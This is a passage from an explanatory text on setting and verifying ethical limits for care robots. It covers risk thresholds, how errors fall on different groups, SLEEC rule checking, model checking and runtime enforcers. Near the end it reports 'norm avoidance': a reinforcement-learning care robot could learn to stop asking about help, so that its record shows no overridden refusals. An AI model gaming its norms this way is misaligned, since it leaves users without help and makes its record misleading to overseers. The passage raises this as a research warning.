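Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, and to control those that remain. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, but it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider cannot choose a limit to fit the test results.

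Some acts should have no tolerated rate. Article 5 of the same Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A care robot's certificate might similarly forbid it to tell a user that help is on the way when it has called nobody. Bans suit acts that the machine never needs to perform, because engineers can often block them completely. The robot could not meet a rule that it must never miss a fall, since no detector is perfect. Bans can also conflict. If one forbids calling for help against a user's refusal and another forbids leaving an injured person without help, the robot has no permitted action when a user falls, breaks a wrist and refuses a call.

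### Who bears the errors

Suppose a fleet of care robots encounters 10,000 falls that leave a person unresponsive, and fails to call for help in ten of them. Its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly the class A limit. But suppose 500 of the falls involved wheelchair users, and all ten failures were among those 500 because the detector had learned only from people who fell while standing. The failure rate for wheelchair users is then 1 in 50.

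A machine that reduces total harm can also harm people who would have been safe without it. Early front airbags in American cars saved many more people than they killed, but they killed some small children who would have survived the same crashes without them. One defence of such a trade is that nobody has a right to keep the old distribution of risk, and that a change which lowers everyone's risk beforehand is fair even to the people it ends up harming. This defence fails if the change raises some group's risk. A certifier should therefore compare the risk to each group with and without the machine. Under the British draft principles, self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That wording would permit a proportionate increase, although the consultation elsewhere opposes improving overall safety at any group's expense.

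The best-known numerical limit on differences between groups is the American *four-fifths rule* for hiring, from federal guidelines of 1978. If an employer selects 50% of the applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Agencies applying the guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business.

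The rule's federal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law, and the department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the federal employment commission plans to rescind much of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. However, California, New York, New Jersey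 and Illinois have written liability for unequal outcomes into state law, and some have also adopted the guidelines, according to Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

Whether or not the rule survives in law, it works badly for rare errors because it compares success rates. The robots called help for 98% of the wheelchair users and 100% of the others, a ratio of 0.98, which passes easily. A limit for care robots has to compare error rates instead. Even then, a maker could meet a required ratio by making the robot worse for the users it serves best. A cap on the error rate in every group gives no such incentive.

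### Fairness measures that conflict

Even a body that wants equal treatment has to decide what to equalise. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had rated Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, and both claims were broadly correct.

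Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed why they can be. Take the care robot's judgement of whether a user who refuses help is too confused to decide. Let *p* be the share of refusals that come from confused users, and *V* the share of the robot's overrides that are justified because the user really was confused. Let *M* be the share of confused refusals that the robot wrongly accepts, and *F* the share of competent refusals that it overrides, which is the class B error rate. Then:

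F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

If *p* differs between two groups, *V*, *M* and *F* can all be the same for both only if the robot never overrides a competent refusal or never catches a confused one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), where the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

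To see the conflict in numbers, imagine 1,000 refusals from users with diagnosed dementia, half of them made while the user is confused, and 1,000 from other users, a tenth of them made while confused. In both groups, the robot overrides 90% of refusals from confused users and 1% of refusals from competent users. In the dementia group it makes 450 justified overrides and 5 unjustified ones, so about 1% of its overrides are wrong. In the other group it makes 90 justified overrides and 9 unjustified ones, so about 9% are wrong. To lower that to about 1% while keeping the 90 justified overrides, engineers would have to cut the unjustified ones from 9 to 1. But then the robot would override competent people with dementia nine times as often as competent people without it (1 in 100 refusals against 1 in 900).

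Class B uses the measure that counts errors from the point of view of the person who refuses. This fits the definition of a moral error, since she is the one the robot wrongs. The nurse who answers the calls might prefer the other measure. The theorems rule out equality between groups on every measure at once, but they do not rule out a ceiling on each measure. In the first version of the example, both groups meet the 1 in 100 limit, and both would also meet a rule that no more than a tenth of overrides may be mistaken.

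### Who may set the limits

All these choices involve values, so it matters who makes them. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops in three parts of Britain about the standard for driverless cars. Participants thought that government should set the standard. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers and trusted independent certification and real-world results most. They were a small group discussing cars, but people are unlikely to be more comfortable with a company deciding how often its robot may ignore a family member.

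The EU has left much of this work to standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to letting these bodies settle what fairness requires, because the bodies' work is technical and tends to exclude the public, which gives them little democratic authority over such questions. If the bodies only record existing consensus, the hard choices pass to developers and users, and the standard creates a false sense of safety. The scholars want standards to require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting instead, so that people with the legitimacy to decide can do so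 locally.

One reply is that standards bodies have always made value judgements. A committee that sets the strength of a child's car seat implicitly decides how many injuries to accept, and few people call that illegitimate. The comparison is fair for class A, where nearly everyone wants fewer missed falls, but much less so for the balance between class A and class B, on which a cautious daughter and her independent mother may disagree. Another reply is that elected institutions keep some control, because the European Commission requests the standards and can adopt its own specifications if they prove inadequate. They do, but officials may overlook a value judgement in a technical annex.

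Local decisions have problems of their own. The manager of a small care home may not have time to study a long test report, and a frail person living alone has little power to negotiate with a manufacturer. It would make sense to divide the decisions, with a public authority setting minimum protections for the gravest errors and users choosing where the consequences fall mainly on them. For the care robot, the record might look like this:

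| Error | Illustrative limit | Further conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: no call for an unresponsive fallen person | 1 in 1,000 cases | Same cap for every user group; no group worse off than with its existing care | Public authority, after hearing users and carers |
| Class B: overriding a competent refusal | 1 in 100 refusals | Same cap for every user group; further reduction wherever practicable | Public authority, with older and disabled people's organisations |
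| Class C: needless interruption | 1 in 20 interruptions | Daily cap | Public authority sets the rate; user sets the daily cap |
| Falsely saying that help is coming | Never permitted | Technical block | Public authority |

Anyone signing such a record should first convert the rates into expected numbers of incidents. Imagine 10,000 robots, each in a home where an unresponsive fall happens once in ten years and the user competently refuses help once a month. The fleet would encounter 1,000 such falls a year, and the class A limit would allow one person to be left without a call. It would also encounter 120,000 competent refusals a year, and the class B limit would allow the robots to override 1,200 of them. A body that found a rate of 1 in 100 reasonable might well decide that 1,200 overrides a year is too many.

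## Turning moral norms into testable requirements

A rule that a robot may override at most 1 in 100 refusals can't be tested until somebody has written down what counts as a refusal and what the robot must do in response. A visiting carer knows without being told that she should draw the curtains before she undresses someone. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that behaviour that people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to state as requirements for a machine.

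Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process, the first three stages of which turn moral norms into testable requirements. Developers list what the machine can sense and do. The people affected then help to turn moral principles into rules, and software checks the rules for faults. Researchers call these SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* explains that such rules govern how a machine responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall goals. For example, a rule could specify when the care robot should interrupt the cooking, but not what to cook.

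### Listing what the machine can do

Capabilities come first because a rule can only refer to things the machine can detect or do. A rule about distressed users is useless in a robot that cannot recognise distress. The list of capabilities contains *events*, which happen at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm or a phone call, and *measures*, which the machine reads when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy.

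Some capabilities create moral problems. A camera that can spot a fall can also film the user undressed or film her visitors. Other capabilities are needed to satisfy a norm. For example, a robot that can detect that its user is unwell should also be able to call for help. The list of capabilities therefore changes during development. The ALMI prototype needed to detect a person on the floor and call emergency support. The researchers consulted the relevant ethical frameworks and, as a result, added a way to check whether the person agrees to the call.

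### From a principle to a rule

The second stage can use the method that *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) develops for a robot that helps people dress. The participants, who include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, start with a broad list of principles drawn from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, law, professional codes, and cultural and religious custom. They do not rank the principles in advance, because the importance of each depends on the situation.

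"Respect autonomy" is too abstract to program, so the participants choose a *proxy*, something concrete that stands in for the principle, such as following the user's instructions. They link the proxy to a capability, here voice recognition, and write a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. Then they look for ways in which obeying the rule could wrong someone. The user might be undressed, so they add an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. But a highly distressed user may badly need the curtains open, so they add a second exception for her. They repeat this process until nobody has a further concern, then move on to the next rule.

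### The parts of a rule

A SLEEC rule has a trigger and a response, and usually a deadline and one or more exceptions. ALMI's fire rule, for example, reads `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define such deadlines exactly in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. The call must come at some moment from the alarm up to and including the two-minute mark. Adding "not" before the response would forbid the call throughout that period.

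Exceptions are easier to get wrong. "The robot calls for help unless the user refuses" seems to forbid the call if the user refuses. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that it only settles what happens if she does not refuse, because one can add, for example, "and if she refuses, it depends on how badly she is hurt" without contradiction. To forbid the call, the rule has to continue with "in which case the robot does not call". An assessor should therefore look for exceptions that lack such an ending, because they remove a duty without replacing it.

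Conditions such as "highly distressed" are also a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Someone still has to decide how much distress justifies opening the curtains.

### The care robot's rules, and how they fail

Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI. In plain English they are:

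- **R1:** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case remind her later.
- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each looks sensible. But imagine that the user falls while cooking and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 now forbids a call until minute 4 has passed. A minute after the fall, the pan she left on the hob sets off the smoke alarm, and R2 requires a call by minute 3. The robot has to break one rule or the other. The same thing happens if the alarm sounds at any time in the first two minutes after the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until just after minute 4, but nobody would want it to wait a minute while the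 kitchen burns. (Calinescu and colleagues discuss the conflict as if the ban lasted 3 minutes. These timings use the 4 minutes in their table of rules.)

R3 has a second fault, which can occur without a fire. It treats an unconscious user's silence as a refusal. It forbids the robot to call for four minutes, and no rule requires a call after that. If the fall detector reports her fall again every three minutes, each report starts a new four-minute ban, so the robot can never call.

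The revised rule, R3', makes two changes. The ban now applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent, so an unresponsive person gets a call within 4 minutes. The ban also lasts 1 minute instead of 4. The first change sends the developers back to the list of capabilities, because the robot now has to find out whether the user is responsive, for example by asking if she is okay and using learned perception to check for a reply. The second change has the following effect when a responsive user falls at minute 0 and refuses help:

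| Smoke alarm sounds | R2 deadline | When the robot may call under R2 and R3 | When it may call under R2 and R3' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | Never | After minute 1, up to minute 2 |
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Never | After minute 1, up to minute 3 |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Never | Minute 2 to minute 4 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | After minute 4, up to minute 5 | Minute 3 to minute 5 |

R3' repairs both faults, but it neither requires nor forbids a call once the minute is over, so a robot that phones at minute 2 against a clear refusal complies with every rule. If the user is competent to refuse, that call is the class B error. R3' also protects a refusal from someone too confused to decide as much as it protects a competent one. A small conflict remains if the alarm comes before the fall. If it sounds 90 seconds before and the robot has not yet called when the user falls, R2 leaves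 it 30 seconds to call, all of them inside the ban. A robot that calls as soon as it hears an alarm avoids this conflict, but R2 doesn't require that.

Another option is to split the call into two capabilities, one for fires and one for falls, and apply the ban only to calls about falls. The fire rule and the fall rule could then never conflict, and the people affected could choose how long a refusal should last without worrying that it would block a call about a fire. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe the robot's software, but this priority does not appear in the written rules, where an assessor would look for it.

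### Four kinds of fault

Tools check SLEEC rules for four faults. The first is *conflict*, when the machine cannot obey all its rules. The conflict between R2 and R3 is situational, because it arises only when the two events happen close together. Other conflicts arise every time a rule is triggered, such as when one rule requires a call within 5 minutes of every fall and another forbids any call for 10 minutes after a fall.

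*Over-restriction* means that the rules permit no way to achieve one of the machine's purposes. R3, for example, permitted no way to get help for an unconscious user. *Insufficiency* means that the rules permit something people have listed as unacceptable, such as the phone call at minute 2 under R3'. A rule is *redundant* if removing it would not permit anything new. For example, a duty to call within 4 minutes of a fall is redundant if another rule requires a call within 2. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but someone may later change one of the rules and forget the other.

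Calinescu and colleagues describe two software tools that search for these faults. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a model of timed processes and compares them in pairs. It finds conflicts and redundancies, including the conflict between R2 and R3. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole rule set into logic and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events could satisfy it. It can find all four faults, and it found that following R3 means abandoning the unresponsive user. To check for insufficiency and over-restriction, it needs people to supply a list of unacceptable behaviours and a list of purposes.

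Checking the whole set of rules together matters because three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. For example, one rule might require the robot to alert a nurse within 5 minutes of a fall, another to send video to the nurse within 5 minutes of the alert, and a third to send no video for 10 minutes after a fall. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three. It could obey the last two, for instance, by never alerting the nurse. However, LEGOS-SLEEC searches for only some classes of situational conflict, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds no problems.

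### How well the tools work

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, among them ALMI, a dressing robot and a hospital triage system. Small teams that included ethicists, lawyers and engineers had written 233 rules for these systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool took less than a minute per system. The teams accepted 68 of the faults it reported as real: 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. Another 6 were false alarms. The paper's abstract gives the number of accepted faults as 62. ALMI's 39 rules contained 3 conflicts and 1 insufficiency.

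The reviewers understandably missed the conflicts, since each involved just two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the machine could read. In their repairs, the teams added a rule in 60% of cases and removed one in only 10%, so the faults in the first drafts were mostly omissions. The people who wrote the rules and judged the faults had no part in building the tool, but they co-wrote the paper, so a trial with outsiders would be more convincing.

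Both tools normally treat the names in a rule as symbols without meaning. Suppose that when the battery is low, one rule mutes all notifications and another sends the user a warning. These rules conflict, but the software cannot detect it because nothing in them connects muting with warning. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to suggest such connections for the same nine systems. A panel of an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 of its 103 suggestions. Adding the accepted connections exposed 13 more faults, including 6 rules that the machine could never obey without breaking another. The panel rejected nearly half the suggestions, so people have to check them before anyone relies on the result.

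In an experiment in the same paper, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia and checked them by hand, leaving 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist, who used an automated checking tool as they wrote, produced 26 rules for the same robot and removed every fault that the tool found, but took at least twice as long. With two people on each side, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from the habits of the people, but 36 faults in 57 rules is a strong argument against relying on careful reading.

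Feng and colleagues also recommend repairing conflicts first, because conflicts distort the other checks. If triggering a rule always leads to a contradiction, every other rule with the same trigger looks redundant, and the tool cannot find bad behaviour in situations the contradiction rules out.

### Standards for finding ethical hazards

No tool can report that the rules permit a bad behaviour if nobody thought to list it. Two published standards can help people think of more such behaviours.

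Under IEEE 7000, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, a team studies where and how people will use a system, then asks those affected which values it could promote or damage. The team considers benefits and harms, duties, and effects on people's character. It ranks the values and derives design requirements from each important one. For the care robot, the team might learn that users value being able to make mistakes in their own kitchens without being watched.

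*BS 8611:2023* (2023), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, gives guidance on identifying potential ethical harm from robots and reducing the risk. It starts from hazards, including psychological and social ones as well as physical ones. It replaced a 2016 edition, with changes to several parts to help users identify ethical risks better. A designer could go through such hazards and ask whether the care robot presents each one. For instance, the designer could ask whether the user might take the robot's friendly voice for affection, or stop phoning her sister because the robot is always there.

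The hazard approach is quicker and gives a small company a starting point, but it works best for known problems. The IEEE process is more likely to discover what matters to these particular users, if the team talks to the right people and listens to them. Using both would be sensible, since Calinescu and colleagues treat both kinds of standard as sources for SLEEC rules.

Neither standard settles hard choices, such as whether a refusal should hold the robot back for one minute or four. IEEE 7000 leaves it to the organisation that carries out the process to rank values, and that organisation may be the company that wants to sell the robot. BS 8611 is a guide, and BSI describes its scope in *Robots and robotic devices* as helping to address hazards only "where possible".

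### When a rule set is complete enough

No list of rules can cover everything. Townsend and colleagues explain that a complete rule would have to include every circumstance that could matter, which would make it too long to use or learn. Their process stops when the participants have no more concerns. This depends heavily on who takes part, and people also stop raising concerns when they are tired. Calinescu and colleagues list the lack of a formal stopping criterion as an unsolved problem.

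A certifier can still ask for completeness relative to a list. Every error in the certificate's record of limits should appear among the unacceptable behaviours that the tool checks, and every task the maker advertises should appear among the purposes. R3' would fail such a check because it permits the robot to override a refusal after a minute. The certifier can also ask whether the team compared every capability with every principle. One pair of experts in a study by Feng and colleagues wrote rules without this guidance and applied the principles to only some of the system's main capabilities. Their 19 rules contained no conflicts or redundancies, so a lack of contradictions is weak evidence that a set of rules is complete.

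### When people disagree

Discussion does not resolve every disagreement, and Townsend and colleagues warn that it can reveal a deeper dispute than anyone expected. They advise participants to record what they agree on, use it to define the remaining dispute, and adopt a policy for cases they cannot resolve. For example, the cautious daughter and her independent mother might both accept that the robot should phone a named neighbour first.

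*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, a later paper by Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), considers a care robot whose user refuses medication. Respect for her autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and the right response may depend on how urgently she needs the drug. People choose the response in advance and the robot only carries it out. To make the choice fairer, the paper recommends John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which participants decide as if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. In experiments the paper cites, people who reasoned this way were more likely to favour the worst off.

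For the fall rule, participants would imagine that they might be the competent woman who wants to be left alone or the confused one with a head injury. This should discourage a manager from choosing whatever produces the fewest complaints. Two people reasoning this way can still disagree about whether an unwanted ambulance is a serious wrong or a minor nuisance. Someone with the authority to decide must then do so and record the reasons.

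### When to cancel

The process may have to stop if the participants cannot agree on a requirement that the robot needs, if the rules demand a capability that nobody can build at an acceptable cost, or if the developers have removed so many troubling capabilities that the robot is no longer useful. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation for any of these reasons as a positive outcome, because it prevents the use of a robot that could violate norms and may expose gaps in regulation or technology.

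R3' could lead to such a decision, because it works only if the robot can tell an unconscious person from one who is awake and silent. If no affordable sensor can do this well enough to meet the class A limit, the maker could drop the fall function and sell a kitchen helper. But families might then buy it believing that it watches over their parents, and it may not be worth its price without that function. A company that has already spent millions on the robot will be tempted to weaken the rule instead. The certifying body would be wise to have the company state, before development begins, which failures would end the project.

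## Proving and enforcing the rules a machine follows

A robot may break its rules even if the rules are good. Before deploying the robot, engineers can try to prove that its software follows the rules in every situation they have modelled. They can also install *runtime enforcement*, a separate component that monitors the robot in use and blocks or changes actions that would break the rules.

### How model checking works

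Most proofs about ethical rules use model checking. Engineers describe every state the system can be in and every step it can take from one state to the next, then write the requirement in a logic that can express time. Software checks every possible sequence of steps against the requirement. If no sequence breaks it, engineers have a proof. Otherwise, the software returns a sequence that does, called a *counterexample*, which shows them how the failure happens.

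Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, checked a smart home that can turn on the lights, start a games console or evacuate the house. Their requirement was:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ♦D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always" and ♦ means "eventually". B(fire) means the program has registered a fire, and D(evacuate) means it has tried to evacuate the house. The software checked every order in which events such as nightfall or a fire could occur, and proved that the requirement held.

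The fire requirement held for two versions of the home with different ethics. One adds up the benefits and harms of each action. The other follows Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means, so it will not start a game to keep the children quiet while a parent watches television. It will start one while the parent wraps the children's Christmas presents, because then the children benefit from the goal. An assessor can therefore check the requirement without deciding which theory is right. But the requirement's "eventually" sets no deadline, so a home that waited an hour to evacuate would also pass.

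The care robot's rules do have deadlines. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the engineers had accidentally prioritised finishing the current task over responding to emergencies. The checker found a case in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the task, and another two before the user agrees to a call and the robot makes it. The rule allows four minutes, so the call comes too late. Each part of the robot works and the user wants help, so the fault is easy to miss in a demonstration where nobody falls during a task. The engineers would have to let a fall interrupt any task that can wait.

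That proof concerns a design diagram, and it covers code generated from the diagram only if the translation preserves the behaviour. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, avoided the translation by checking a Java program directly, on a modified virtual machine that runs the program along all its possible paths. They still had to write a simplified environment for the program to act in.

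### Proving that a robot chooses the lesser wrong

The program they checked was a *consequence engine*, which simulates each action open to a robot, rates the harm it would cause and passes on only the least harmful actions. Winfield and other researchers had already tried the idea on small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a target while others, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The first robot could save them by getting in their way. It always saved a single "human", but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%.

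Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scenario on a grid of 25 squares and tried to prove that no human ever falls into the hole. The proof failed because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They could prove only the weaker claim that a human in danger does not fall in if the robot has a safe path to her.

They then checked the engine on its own. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or either has a collision. That makes 2^16 (65,536) cases. The engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. It chose one that put the robot in the hole only when every alternative was at least as bad under its ranking. With ten actions instead of four, there would be 2^40 cases, about a trillion. This growth is the main drawback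 of model checking, according to *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016).

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a similar proof for a robot that ranks its tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids harming people or letting them come to harm, the second requires obedience, and the third requires the robot to protect itself. The checker tried every way two or three tasks could compare under each law. Whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every other task broke the first or the second.

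This guarantee is useful for a machine that cannot prevent all harm. It shows that the robot follows its ranking, but Asimov's laws are a poor ranking, and the researchers used them only as a test case. They also checked whether a ranking gives the right answer in clear cases, for an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its ranking treats harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, to the aircraft and to property. The possible landing sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker tested every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

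### The smart home that would not evacuate

A check of this kind can expose a fault that everyone involved has overlooked. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives an example from another version of the smart home, which follows the *principle of double effect*. This principle comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad results. The software permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

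1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The consequences are good on balance.

Suppose a fire starts at night. If the lights are on or it is daylight, people can see. If they can see and the home tries to evacuate them, they leave, which makes them safe. The developers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, because lights use electricity.

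Turning on the lights and evacuating the house has a total utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so it easily meets the fifth condition. To test the fourth, the software works out what would happen if the lights were off and the home did everything else the same. Nobody could see, so nobody would leave or be safe. The lights being on is therefore a means to people's safety, and because its utility is negative, the fourth condition forbids the plan. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out. The home has no permitted way to save the people in it, all because of the cost of some electricity. (The published model is a simplified one that also lists the lights being on as an intended consequence. Read literally, it breaks the second condition too, but the fourth would block the evacuation even without that entry.)

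This example is a strong argument against the view, held by some researchers, that a system is correct by construction if the people affected can read its values and approve them. A family would probably agree that wasting electricity is slightly bad, that safety matters far more and that good ends do not justify bad means. Each statement is reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone works out what they imply together. Even the developers had not fully grasped the fourth condition. A checker can find the fault without anyone anticipating it, provided someone uses it to test whether the home always evacuates in a fire, by day and by night.

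The developers at first disagreed about how to fix this. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then applies to the electricity use, which doesn't help anyone see, so no bad consequence is a means to safety and the home may evacuate people. This fix changes the verdict by changing only how the model divides up causes, so an assessor should examine the causal model as closely as the values.

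### Enforcing the rules while the machine works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that adds an enforcer alongside a robot's existing control software. The enforcer repeats a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge). The monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". The enforcer applies the rules to these conditions to determine what duty, if any, the robot has. The executor turns the duty into tasks, which the control software carries out instead of what it had planned. Because the rules are separate from the control software, staff can change them without rebuilding the robot.

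The researchers wrote nine rules for the care robot in the diabetes rehabilitation centre. Three cover the start of a training session, two cover the training itself and two cover mealtimes. The other two apply at any time and cover requests for a patient's data and for food between meals. In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the enforcer chose the expected duty every time. It added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The time taken by the component that runs the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth is unlikely to matter soon, since the component took only 15 milliseconds to run a set of about 40 rules.

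These results are weak evidence of how the robot would behave on a ward. The tests used simulated conditions, so they did not cover camera or microphone errors. The researchers demonstrated only one rule on a real humanoid robot, without its time limits. The measured delay also ends when the instruction reaches the robot, which may have to get into a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing. A robot that finished with the pasta first could receive its instruction in a tenth of a second and still call for help too late.

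The expected answers in the tests came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses, so a perfect score is not evidence that the rules are good. Under that interpretation, an exception applies only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions also hold. Under one training rule, the robot encourages a patient who stops early, asks what she wants if it has already encouraged her, and calls a nurse if she then turns out to have a physical problem. So if a patient stops because her knee hurts, the robot encourages her first. The researchers intended this and leave severe problems to the robot's main software.

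The mealtime rule has the same structure, with a worse result. Its last exception tells the robot to alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but this exception follows others for patients who are asleep and for those in REM sleep. Under the formal translation, a patient who is awake, at risk and not ready to eat gets only a reminder about her meal. The enforcer would make this mistake every time, and four experts reviewed the rule and left this wording in place.

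### Governors and supervisors

Earlier systems took a similar approach to runtime enforcement. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Arkin's group with the first, an *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons. It intercepts any proposal to use lethal force, gathers the evidence in logical form and vetoes the proposal if it breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. If the proposal passes, the governor looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with the least collateral damage. The designers assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, although doing so is most of the difficulty in a war.

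Most systems of this kind can only veto or rank what the underlying machine proposes. That is not enough for a care robot, whose gravest error is to do nothing when someone needs help. A later governor can start an action itself. It monitors a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, who may misread the patient because the disease can leave the face without expression. If it detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, it intervenes with words or gestures. SLEEC@run.time can also start an action, because its rules impose duties as well as bans.

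A *normative supervisor* does a similar job for an agent that has learned its behaviour from rewards. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, attached one to a program that plays the video game Pac-Man, with rules such as a "vegan" ban on eating ghosts. The supervisor intervenes only when the program's move breaks a rule. If every available move breaks one, it picks the least bad move and records the violation, and the researchers used these records to write better rules. It can also apply duties that arise only after a violation, such as a robot's duty to apologise after overriding a user's refusal. An alternative called *shielding* works out which moves are safe before the agent starts, so it cannot adapt if the rules change during use.

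Such components are poor at predicting the later effects of an action. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their consequence engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless action will leave the robot with only bad options. For example, a care robot could obey every rule all afternoon while its battery ran down, and then be unable to call anyone.

One response is to teach the agent the rules during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a supervisor to decide when to punish a learning agent. But *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) warns of *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to game its norms. A care robot that lost points for overriding refusals might learn not to ask whether the user wanted help, and its record would then show no overridden refusals.

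### Proving that a failure is rare

Engineers cannot rule out some failures, such as a missed fall, but they can use *probabilistic model checking* to show that the chance of such a failure stays below a limit. They assign probabilities to the steps in the model, and software calculates how likely the failure is across all executions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, report that engineers already use the method to assess safety integrity levels, which are the acceptable failure rates in many technical standards. In one early case, researchers checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and traced the causes of the violations.

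The class A limit, for unresponsive people left without a call, fits this form:

P≤0.001 [ ♦ missed ]

The "missed" state means that the deadline has passed without a call, and the model starts from the fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot checks the room four times before the deadline, that each check has a 0.85 probability of detecting the fall, and that the phone fails 4 times in 10,000. The probability that all four checks fail to detect it is 0.15^4, or about 0.0005. Adding the probability of a phone failure gives about 0.0009, just inside the limit.

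This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If 1 in 100 falls happens behind the sofa, where the camera cannot see, the robot misses about 1 fall in 90. The proof is still correct for a home without this blind spot. An assessor needs to know where each probability came from and which failures have a common cause.

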